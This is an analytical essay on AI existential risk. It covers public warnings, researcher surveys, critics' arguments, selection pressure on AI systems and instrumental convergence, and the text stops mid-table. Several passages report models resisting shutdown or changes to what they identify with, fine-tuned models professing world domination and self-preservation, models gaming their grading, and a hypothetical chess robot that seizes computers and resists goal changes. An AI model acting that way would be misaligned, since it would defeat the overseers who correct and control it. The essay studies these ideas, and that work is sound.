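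They asked only for more research, and named four non-profit institutes as almost the only places doing it. When the University of Cambridge (2014) publicised the piece, it mentioned that Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were advisers to one of these, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, added little argument. On 3 August 2014 he tweeted that Bostrom's book was worth reading and that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second tweet he hoped that people were not just the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer's main software. *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reprints both tweets.

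In October 2014, Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon", and compared AI developers to the man in stories who is sure that his pentagram and holy water will control the demon. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that he also wanted international regulation. The comparison fits Bostrom's argument poorly, because demons are malicious and his argument does not depend on AI being hostile. News reports also tend to leave out Musk's qualifications when they say he called AI our biggest existential threat. The longer quotation in CSER's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* includes "if I had to guess" and "probably".

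Hawking returned to the subject on 2 December 2014, when the BBC asked him about the new software that helped him speak. He said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that his reason was again self-improvement, which slow biological evolution could not match. This covers the speed and power in Bostrom's argument but leaves out the goals. Hawking later filled part of this gap by saying that the real risk was competence, not malice. The same BBC report quotes Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot and expected people to stay in charge for "a decently long time". Even he thought nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

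In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark helped to found, published an open letter asking for research to make AI reliable and beneficial. The signatories included Hawking, Musk, Russell, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, and Peter Norvig, Russell's co-author on the standard AI textbook. Their signatures show support for safety research, but not necessarily fear of extinction. Only an attached document raised the possibility of losing control of superintelligences, and Tegmark wanted a text that both worried and unworried researchers could sign. One signatory, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, thought that one-sided press coverage of the risks was giving his field a bad name.

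Gates gave the reason closest to Bostrom's. In an interview on 21 January 2015, quoted in the forum post *Bill Gates*, he described the long-term problem as a strong AI that controls resources and has goals that conflict with human ones. He did not want anyone to stop or slow down because of it. A week later he answered a question about superintelligence on Reddit, and Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* prints his reply. He expected that machines would first do many jobs for us, which should be good if managed well, and that a few decades later they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with Musk and did not understand "why some people are not concerned".

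In March 2015 Gates and Musk discussed AI with Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, at the Boao Forum in China (Liu, 2015, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*). Musk compared AI to nuclear energy, a better comparison than his earlier one to a demon. Releasing nuclear energy is easy, he said, but containing it safely is very difficult, so people should put far more effort into AI safety than into advancing AI. By the end of that year he had helped found OpenAI. Gates said that he took the risk just as seriously and would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book, according to CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015). Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, quotes Gates's question about people who dismiss the concern: "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?"

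### The warnings since 2023

Later statements were shorter and asked for more. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reprints. The statement says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, also signed. They had shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The statement gives no reason for its claim, which made it easier for people with different reasons to sign.

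In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Hinton and Bengio signed this statement too, along with Richard Branson and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. People can accept the 2023 statement without wanting a ban, which raises separate questions about enforcement and lost benefits.

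The warnings of 2026 came from inside AI companies. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, having worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports his accusation that neither company was acting responsibly. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* describes a departing employee accusing AI companies of "gambling with our lives".

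Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, where he leads alignment science, wrote in the same week that he saw a greater than 10 per cent chance that AI "could kill all humans" within the next decade. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) carries the BBC's report of his post. His estimate was about what AI might become. He judged the models then on sale to be low-risk, as the Center for AI Safety reported that month in its newsletter, *AISN #81*.

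Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI from human feedback, backed the warning within days. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". By November he was more specific, telling the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (*'Sock puppets'*, Forbes Australia, 2026). He attributed the risk to training rather than malice, saying that training rewards models for high scores and not for actually helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. Hinton told the same audience that superintelligence is closer than people had expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

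Several of these people have estimated the probability of disaster, but their estimates cover different outcomes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) includes Hinton's figure of 50 per cent in a list of estimates of extinction after people lose control of a superintelligence. In 2023 Bengio gave a 20 per cent probability that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave 10 to 25 per cent for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which most people might survive. Hubinger's figure covers only the death of everyone within ten years. A person could consistently accept Amodei's estimate and think Hubinger's far too high.

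### How much should endorsements count?

If Hawking, Musk and Gates had each studied the question separately and reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be fairly strong evidence. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the initial chance of serious danger is 10 per cent, and a competent judge is twice as likely to warn if the danger is real as if it is not. Three independent warnings would raise the chance to about 47 per cent. If all three judges simply trusted the same book, their warnings would count as roughly one, and the chance would rise only to about 18 per cent. The early warnings were closer to the second case, since Musk and Gates both recommended Bostrom, and Gates said he agreed with Musk. The 2014 op-ed is more independent, because it appeared before the book and drew on Good.

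The same problem affects a survey from November 2026, in which the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). Their median answer was 10 per cent, and nine in ten answered between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent. Kauk does not count these as 241 opinions, since the models probably repeat what people have written, including published polls of experts. About 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

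Another objection is that the early names did not know enough about AI. The law professor Ryan Calo has pointed out that most of them had no training in it. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) made the same complaint and described Musk and Gates as supplying the cash and the clout. The complaint was largely fair about Musk, Gates and Hawking, but it overlooks Russell. Hawking and Wilczek were still worth hearing on whether physics allows a computer to surpass a brain, though they had no special knowledge of whether engineers could give such a machine safe goals. Bostrom's argument needs an answer to both questions.

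By 2026 the objection was much weaker, because Hinton, Bengio, Christiano and Hubinger all have the training that Hawking lacked. But AI experts also disagree with each other. LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thinks the fear of AI ruling humanity is science fiction. Skill at building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects on the world. Kauk mentions a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, estimated existential risk at about a tenth of the specialists' figure.

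Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who helped to develop virtual reality, thinks that talk of superintelligence resembles religion. The likeness is real, since such talk includes an almost all-powerful being, a coming end of the world and, in the hopeful version, an escape from death. Michael I. Jordan, a leading researcher in machine learning, said in October 2026 that the fear comes from science fiction. Musk's demon and the op-ed's use of a Johnny Depp film make both complaints easier to believe. Lanier and Jordan give reasons to suspect that some people believe the warning because it makes a good story. However, a claim can resemble a religious prophecy or a film plot and still be true. Their complaints also do not answer Christiano's point about models that game their grading, which is a claim about how training works that researchers can test.

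The most cynical explanation is that the warnings are good for business. A critic named O'Sullivan argued in December 2025 that talk of catastrophe serves the companies that issue it. A firm may attract investors by saying its product could end the world, and strict safety rules may cost a small competitor more than a large one. Company heads have also kept building what they warn about. Sam Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and now runs OpenAI.

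The business explanation does not fit the date of that remark well. Altman wrote it in early 2015, some months before he and Musk helped to found OpenAI, so he had no such company to advertise. The explanation fits people who resign even less well. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and Coxon quit Anthropic and attacked both of the companies that had employed him. Hubinger is a harder case because he still works for Anthropic, but telling customers that your industry may kill them within ten years is at least an unusual way to promote a company. Self-interest can also lead a company to play down the danger, since a company that wants to avoid regulation gains if people think the danger is imaginary.

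A resignation is good evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong. In 1954, members of a small group in Chicago gave up jobs and possessions because they expected a flood to destroy the world on 21 December. Coxon, by contrast, had worked on the systems he was warning about, but his resignation is still better evidence of how worried he was than of how likely the disaster is.

### What researchers say in surveys

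Public figures decide for themselves whether to speak out, and a journalist can always find one alarmed researcher among the many thousands who work on AI. A survey reduces this problem. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues received answers from 2,778 people who had published at six leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025). Katja Grace, who leads the survey, also examined Bostrom's case for a rapid takeoff.

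Grace's team randomly assigned each researcher one of three versions of the main question. In the general version, researchers estimated the probability that advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk reports that 1,321 people answered it, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. The other versions, one of which covered the next hundred years, had medians of 5 or 10 per cent.

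Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, objected that questions like these promote the idea they are supposed to measure. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. Grace answers several such criticisms in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, the group that runs the survey. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before they saw any mention of extinction. About 95 per cent of those who started the survey finished it, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions.

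Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part, which leaves more room for bias. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the median would be too high. Grace's best reply is that researchers who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. Fear of the subject is unlikely to be why they took part.

Dietterich's refusal suggests a different bias, in which sceptics decline to take part. Grace estimates from a tiny informal poll that opinions like his might explain about 10 per cent of the non-responses. She thinks this unlikely, and says that it would have little effect anyway. But the effect could be larger. Of every 100 people invited, 85 did not answer, and 10 per cent of those is eight or nine people. If they all thought the risk was zero, adding their answers to the 15 received would probably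 pull the median below 5 per cent.

Even so, about half of the respondents, or roughly 1,400 published AI researchers, put the risk at 5 per cent or more. This refutes the claim that people who know the field don't worry, but it is much weaker support for any particular number. Grace sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and wants people to treat them as rough estimates. The answers also predate most of the developments that alarmed Coxon and Christiano.

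A larger survey by University College London seems to contradict hers. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports that the team asked more than 4,000 researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4 per cent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and the loss of jobs. A further 4 per cent named alignment and control, which is close to Bostrom's subject. According to AI Impacts, only 4 per cent of those invited responded.

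The two results are compatible because the surveys used different questions. A man may think he has a one in five chance of dying of heart disease and still worry most about the rent. Karanam's figures show that extinction is not the chief concern of most AI researchers, but not that most consider its probability negligible, since nobody in that survey had to estimate it.

In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. They may have feared extinction, but they could also have been concerned about jobs, misinformation or any of the other worries in Karanam's list.

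## Why do critics say that AI has no hostility of its own?

LeCun, like Hinton and Bengio, expects AI to become more intelligent than people, but he does not expect it to want power. He thinks people who fear a takeover confuse intelligence with a wish to be in charge. He argues that evolution gave some people that wish, and that machines lack it because they did not evolve.

### The argument from evolution

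LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made this case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American. They described intelligence as the ability to learn things and use them to achieve an aim. Intelligence in this sense helps a system reach a goal but doesn't give it one, just as a satnav can find the quickest way to the seaside without wanting to go there.

Animals got their goals from natural selection, which built survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems as instincts. It also favoured intelligence, as it did horns, claws and flight, because these traits helped animals survive and reproduce. Our own ancestors were often violent primates, among whom clever individuals could gain rank and so have more offspring. People are therefore used to seeing intelligence and ambition together, and they expect both in a machine.

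AI systems did not go through natural selection and had no need to develop a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun wrote that in AI "intelligence and survival are decoupled", so intelligence can serve whatever goals people choose. They concluded that even a sentient AI would not want to take over the world. They still expected people to use AI in weapons and cited a prediction that it could eventually displace 47 per cent of American jobs, but they thought the robots would remain under human command even in the worst case.

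Zador and LeCun start from almost the same premise as Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which is that intelligence does not determine goals. Bostrom infers that a very intelligent machine might have a terrible goal, while Zador and LeCun infer that it will have the goal we give it.

The critics' argument also assumes, without defending it, that only natural selection can produce a drive to dominate. If something else can, AI could have such a drive even though natural selection did not produce AI, for example by copying it from humans.

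### Elephants, orangutans and advisers

Zador and LeCun pointed to other clever animals to argue that intelligence and dominance are separate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males occasionally fight over them. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies. The males live in looser groups and often fight, because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Male and female elephants are presumably about equally intelligent, so intelligence can't explain why only the males fight. Zador and LeCun suggested that testosterone has more to do with it. They added that the people who seek power are rarely the cleverest.

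Futurism quotes a post in which LeCun says that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and asks why anyone should feel threatened by leading smarter machines. In another post, reported in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he said that humans would remain the "apex species" because they would still set the agenda. He called equating intelligence with dominance the main fallacy in the debate about existential risk. In his view, a highly intelligent AI would have no desire to take charge.

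Animals such as female elephants are good evidence that a creature can be clever without wanting rank. They are weaker evidence that it can be clever without trying to preserve itself, since a female elephant with no interest in rank will still run from a fire.

The comparison with staff is weaker. An adviser is usually only somewhat cleverer than the minister, and both depend on the same police and courts. Even so, some subordinates take over, as Stalin did from the post of general secretary, which had looked like a dull administrative job. LeCun could reply that Stalin had an evolved appetite for power and that engineers would not give one to a machine. But LeCun also says that AI assistants will have hardwired drives, which their designers would choose. If so, a machine's obedience would depend on how well engineers did their work, not just on its lack of an evolutionary past.

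### The charge of projection

To explain why so many intelligent people fear AI, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) wrote in *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating* that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He attributes history's despots and serial killers to natural selection acting on "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in one species of primate. He found it revealing that many people who predict disaster never imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to kill innocent people or rule over them. He later joked that women are an advanced form of intelligence that does not turn into a ruthless conquistador.

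The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes the joke approvingly in an essay for Human Progress, a website about improvements in human life. But he adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals. This is a large concession, because Bostrom's main fear is a machine that resists being switched off or given different goals.

Pinker also expected engineers to build in safeguards out of common sense, as they do with table saws and space heaters. He thought they would have plenty of time, because progress in AI was "hype-defyingly slow". Progress since 2015 has been much faster than he expected, so engineers have less time to learn from their mistakes. His point about projection, however, does not depend on the pace of progress.

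Readers of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* complained that Pinker had misunderstood his opponents, who do not claim that a clever tool will develop a lust for domination. The readers are right about Bostrom, though Musk's talk of summoning a demon was easier for Pinker to criticise. People can also project reassuring qualities onto machines. The loyal adviser and the woman with no interest in conquest are products of evolution too, so their behaviour is no better a guide to how a machine would act than Stalin's.

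### Three meanings of "no hostility"

The claim that AI has no hostility can mean three things:

- AI has no evolved drive to dominate, like the one that makes male elephants fight.
- AI has no ill will, so it does not hate people or want to hurt them for its own satisfaction.
- AI will not act against people's interests.

A landlord who evicts a family to sell the flat may have no urge to rule them and may even like them. But he is still acting against them, and his lack of a grudge will be little comfort to the family.

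By 2003, Bostrom had accepted that a superintelligence might have no drive to dominate and no ill will. He warned that imagining such a machine as a kind of person was "a most fecund source of misconceptions". He wrote that its mind might work so differently from ours that it would avoid some human errors but make others that "not even the most hapless human would make". The machine servant he imagined has no wish to rule, and his paperclip maximiser has no grudge against anyone. He published this twelve years before Pinker's essay and sixteen years before Zador and LeCun's article.

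The critics therefore spend much of their effort on claims that Bostrom does not dispute. They need to show that a machine without ambition or malice would not act against people. Zador and LeCun argue that AI will serve the goals we set for it. But the machine in Bostrom's story about the electrodes serves the goal its programmers set, and the sponsor would be horrified by the result. A machine might also resist people as a means to an ordinary end. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot might resist being switched off because it could then no longer fetch the coffee.

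The critics say that machines *will not* have human motives, which is a stronger claim than Bostrom's, who said only that they *need not*. Whether machines have such motives depends on how people make them. Competition between AI systems could favour those that preserve themselves, and training on human writing could pass on human motives that nobody chose to include.

### Could competition produce selfish machines?

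Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that AI is not exempt from natural selection, which does not require genes or even living things. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for selection. Individuals must differ (variation), later generations must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness). AI seems to meet all three, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever sells.

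Hendrycks asks us to imagine two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other so involved in a company's daily work that removing it would be a nuisance. The company is more likely to keep the second, even though nobody wanted a system that was hard to remove. Similarly, an AI told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it, and so may make more money for its owner.

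Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps a system spread at the expense of others, whatever the system feels or intends. His example from nature is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that has no hostility towards ants but makes them climb blades of grass so that grazing animals will eat both ant and parasite.

Hendrycks supports his argument with the Price equation, a formula for how selection changes the average value of a trait. If every copy exactly resembles its original, the equation is

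$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w}$$

Here *z* is the trait, such as how hard a system is to switch off, and *w* is the number of copies or successors it leaves. The bars mean averages, and Δ the change from one generation to the next. The covariance is positive if systems that are harder to switch off tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

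Suppose 1 per cent of systems are hard to switch off, and these leave 10 per cent more successors than the others in each generation. After 48 generations they make up about half of all systems. If they leave 10 per cent fewer instead, they make up less than 0.01 per cent. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, so showing that AI meets them does not show that it will become selfish.

Boudry made essentially this objection in *The Selfish Machine* (2024), written with Simon Friederich, a philosopher who is much more worried about AI than Boudry is. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but compare it to dog breeding. For thousands of years people have killed dogs that attacked them or kept those dogs from breeding, and most breeds are now friendly. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control.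 By this standard AI is domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. Boudry wrote in an earlier essay for Human Progress that GPT-4 is not producing GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild.

In that essay, Boudry also writes that he thinks AI systems should be docile, as willing to let people switch them off as a cow in a Douglas Adams novel is to be eaten. The cow comes to the restaurant table and recommends the best cuts of its own body. Real cattle are not a very encouraging precedent, since after thousands of years of breeding they still kick and bleat when distressed.

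Hendrycks expects commercial competition to make AI less safe. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition made flying safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. After a bomb destroyed a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, investigators found serious security failures, and the legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. They admit that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft, because it has many uses and engineers understand little of how it works inside. But they note that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding genes, sometimes with harmful results such as a poisonous potato.

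The comparison with aviation works best for faults that customers can see, such as a plane crash or a chatbot threatening a user, because companies have a reason to remove them. A company may not notice that it can no longer do without its AI, or may notice and still be satisfied with the product. Selection could therefore make AI both politer and harder to switch off.

Boudry and Friederich also consider a machine that behaves well only because it knows that people are selecting for good behaviour. They object that such a machine would have to be selfish already, so its deception cannot explain how it became selfish. This is a good answer to Hendrycks, but it is little reassurance if training can make a system selfish without natural selection. They also warn that domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how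 well they kill.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The argument resumed in April 2026 with a warning from evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and AI researcher Luc Steels, reported by the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They said that AI capable of Darwinian evolution might soon appear and would be especially hard to control. They distinguish "breeder" settings, where people choose which systems survive, from "ecosystem" settings, where systems copy themselves and compete without human control.

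Ecosystem settings already exist on a small scale. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* describes one of the trio's examples, a program called Tierra in which digital organisms copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in Tierra, and then parasites of those parasites. Nobody selected for them, and they had no human writing to imitate. Tierra ran in a sealed environment and its organisms were simple, but it refutes any claim that only biological organisms can evolve selfish behaviour.

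Boudry accepts this but does not think leading AI systems are close to such a setting. The trio's most advanced example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which repeatedly rewrites code-writing programs and tests the new versions. Boudry points out that people set the tests, and a program's results largely determine whether it produces successors.

The trio object that many AI models are free for anyone to copy and alter. Even if the original developer selects for docility, later users may select for addictiveness or the ability to get past filters. Boudry answers that this is still breeding, just as thousands of farmers bred the crops of the Middle Ages without a central plan. He would blame addictive AI on the people who wanted it, as he blames tobacco companies for addictive cigarettes. He may be right about who is to blame, but a system that someone bred to evade controls is still dangerous.

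Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also point out that farmers breed animals for things like milk and fur, while developers breed AI for intelligence, "closing the very gap that enables human control". Boudry replies that chess programs now far surpass grandmasters and are no harder to control than before. But a chess program can only play chess, while a system that can write software and find weaknesses in other people's computers has abilities that would help it escape.

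Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders can judge a complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss a rare but catastrophic failure. If a system fails once in 100,000 uses, a thousand tests will miss the fault about 99 per cent of the time, but a million uses a day will produce about ten failures. Müller et al. also say that AI systems have already copied themselves without anyone telling them to, which could allow a shift from breeding to uncontrolled evolution. Rana and Singh (2026) object in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators have no measurable threshold for deciding when a system has become able to evolve.

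Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, without a final catastrophe, and he supports a ban on releasing AI agents that copy themselves. All these writers agree that blind selection could produce machines that fight to survive. If AI systems began to reproduce and compete without supervision, Zador and LeCun's explanation of why animals have a survival instinct would apply to machines too, and would count against their own position.

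### Motives learned from human writing

Language models could also acquire human motives without evolving, because they learn from the writing of people, who did evolve. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant that users talk to. Anthropic's shorter account, *Persona selection model*, says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that the company "wouldn't know how to train an AI assistant that's not human-like".

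Marks and colleagues therefore recommend "anthropomorphic reasoning about AI psychology", which is close to what Bostrom warned against in 2003 and Pinker mocked in 2015. Bostrom's warning made sense for a machine whose goals programmers wrote from scratch, but it applies less well to one that has learned from millions of human stories, arguments and confessions.

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested whether what people write about AI affects how it behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on varying amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. Extra documents about misbehaving AI made the models noticeably more likely to misbehave, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Stories about hostile machines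 may therefore make real AI behave slightly worse, but developers can use the same effect to make it behave better.

Training on something narrow can also bring out a broadly unpleasant character. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models that researchers had fine-tuned, or trained further, on wrong trivia answers or bad code. When the researchers asked what the models would do with complete freedom, the answers included world domination and self-preservation, and one model said it would promote fascism. The persona selection model offers a possible explanation. In human writing, someone who deliberately gives false answers is often a villain in other ways, so a model that learns the dishonesty may take on the rest of the character.

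Such answers may be only words. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) reports that longer prompts increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, and that prompts that constrained how the models described themselves reduced it in most of them. The paper concludes that the models were recombining what people have written about survival and had no will to live. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, takes a similar view of deception. A moth whose wings deceive birds is more likely to survive and pass on its genes, whereas a language model in use gains nothing for itself by deceiving anyone. He thinks a model that lies in a story about a rogue AI is not scheming, just as a model that declares its love in a romance is not in love.

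Later evidence makes it harder to dismiss all of this as imitation of familiar stories about survival. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026), researchers taught five models different ideas of what they were. One version learned that it was its weights, the numbers produced by training. Another learned that it was a single running copy, and others that they were a family of models, a goal or a set of preferences. The training text contained no intentions, actions or instructions to protect anything.

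The models nevertheless became more likely to reject an operation that would end whatever they had learned to identify with. The increase was 45 percentage points for models that identified with their weights, 52 for a running copy, 27 for a family, 24 for preferences and 8 for a goal. They did not become more resistant to change in general, and often became more willing to accept changes to the other things. This suggests that a model can combine a new idea of what it is with a general habit of self-protection that it probably learned from human writing.

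If so, Zador and LeCun may be wrong to conclude that language models will have no tendency to protect themselves, even if they are right that nobody bred the models to survive. Hostility is still not inevitable, because human writing also contains a great deal of kindness and obedience. But LeCun can no longer rely on the fact that AI did not evolve, and has to show that developers can control which human habits a model learns.

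Whether a model has a motive or only imitates one also matters less than Boudry suggests, because the harm can be the same either way. Boudry accepts the practical point, and says that imitation of human deceit is reason enough not to give today's AI agents unrestricted access to your email and bank account.

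## How could a machine do harm without hatred or feelings?

Bostrom and his defenders think a machine could harm people without feeling anything, even if it had neither evolved human motives nor picked them up from human writing. It might destroy something people need as a side effect of its work, or it might act against people because they could interrupt that work.

### Harm as a side effect

Bostrom compares the danger to what people have done to other animals. People have wiped out many species, usually because they had another use for the habitat and seldom because they hated the animals. For example, a farmer may like frogs and still destroy their habitat by draining a marsh to grow wheat.

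Hawking gave a similar example when he made his remark about competence and malice on Reddit in 2015. He said that someone running a hydroelectric project would flood an anthill in the area without hating ants. In the most famous version, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but that you are "made out of atoms" it could put to another use.

The idea that a machine might kill people for their atoms is the least convincing part of this argument. Eight billion people together weigh roughly 400 million tonnes, less than a quarter of the steel that industry makes in a year, and raw materials are easier to get elsewhere. Loss of habitat is a more serious worry. People need farmland, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures, and a machine that covered the continents with solar panels and computers could take these away, killing people without attacking them.

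These comparisons show that indifference can be deadly when one side is much more powerful. But AI differs from a farmer who harms frogs, because engineers build it to be useful to people. Bostrom's defenders therefore have to explain how a machine that people built for their own benefit could ignore something they value.

### What the objective leaves out

Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, explained how any system that optimises could do harm. If it is optimising a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

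For example, suppose an AI system runs a paper mill on a river that supplies ten units of water a day. It sends *x* units to the mill and leaves *y* units for the fish. Its score is the amount of paper, at one point per unit of water:

$$\max\ x \quad \text{subject to} \quad x + y = 10,\quad x, y \ge 0$$

Each unit of water moved from the river to the mill adds a point, so the score is highest when the mill gets all ten units (*x* = 10) and the river gets none (*y* = 0). The fish die, even though the score gives no points for killing them.

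Suppose the people in the town want both paper and fish, and that *x* times *y* measures how well off they are.

| Water for the mill | Water for the fish | Score | Value to the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A weak system that can only raise the mill's share from one unit to five makes the town better off with each increase. A stronger system empties the river, though people who had seen the weak one help might reasonably have expected it to do even more good.

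*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves a more general version, in a model where the things people value compete for resources. If more of anything the score includes always raises it, and the system settles on a final state, everything the score leaves out ends up at its minimum. The paper adds that this final state is not always bad. If the law required four units of water to stay in the river, the minimum would be four and the fish might survive.

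Russell's claim is also less certain when a system doesn't maximise anything. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that extremes are likely when a system pushes a variable as high or low as it can, but less clearly so when the variable only has to reach a plausible value. A mill with a target of seven units of water has no use for the other three. However, if its objective is to maximise the probability of having seven, it may still kill the fish by storing the other three in case of drought.

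One remedy is to include the fish in the score, but this works only if people list everything that matters, or at least everything the system could affect. If the score were *x* times *y*, the system would divide the water equally between paper and fish. If boats also need some of the water and nobody remembered to include them, the system would still give five units each to paper and fish and leave the boats aground.

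Economists call such unpriced damage an externality, and Russell has said they are making essentially the same point. A government can measure pollution from a mill and tax it. He thinks a system that changes what people believe or want is much harder to put a price on, because nobody knows how to measure the damage.

### Goals that serve other goals

A machine can cause side effects without noticing people, but in the second kind of harm it takes people into account because they might stop it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems of any design would protect themselves and gather resources, even with harmless goals, "unless explicitly counteracted". He illustrated this with a chess robot in a conference talk and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009).

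A robot whose goal is to play chess can't play if someone turns it off, so by its own standard being turned off is a very bad result. More computers would help it play better, so it has reason to break into other machines and copy itself. Omohundro said it would behave like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess". The robot also has reason to stop anyone from changing its goal. Omohundro illustrated this with an agent that loves books. If someone reprogrammed it to burn books, it would work against everything it had been trying to achieve, so it has reason to prevent the change.

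No chess program has ever behaved like this. An ordinary one considers only moves on the board, so it can't plan to avoid being unplugged. Omohundro's argument applies to a system that can predict how its actions will affect the wider world, including its own future, and choose its actions accordingly.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, considered the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. He wrote that nobody would say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, but that most do it to avoid trouble that would spoil their other plans. In his own version, the instrumental convergence thesis, he listed five instrumental goals that would help with a wide range of final goals, and allowed exceptions to each.

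| Instrumental goal | Why it usually helps | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
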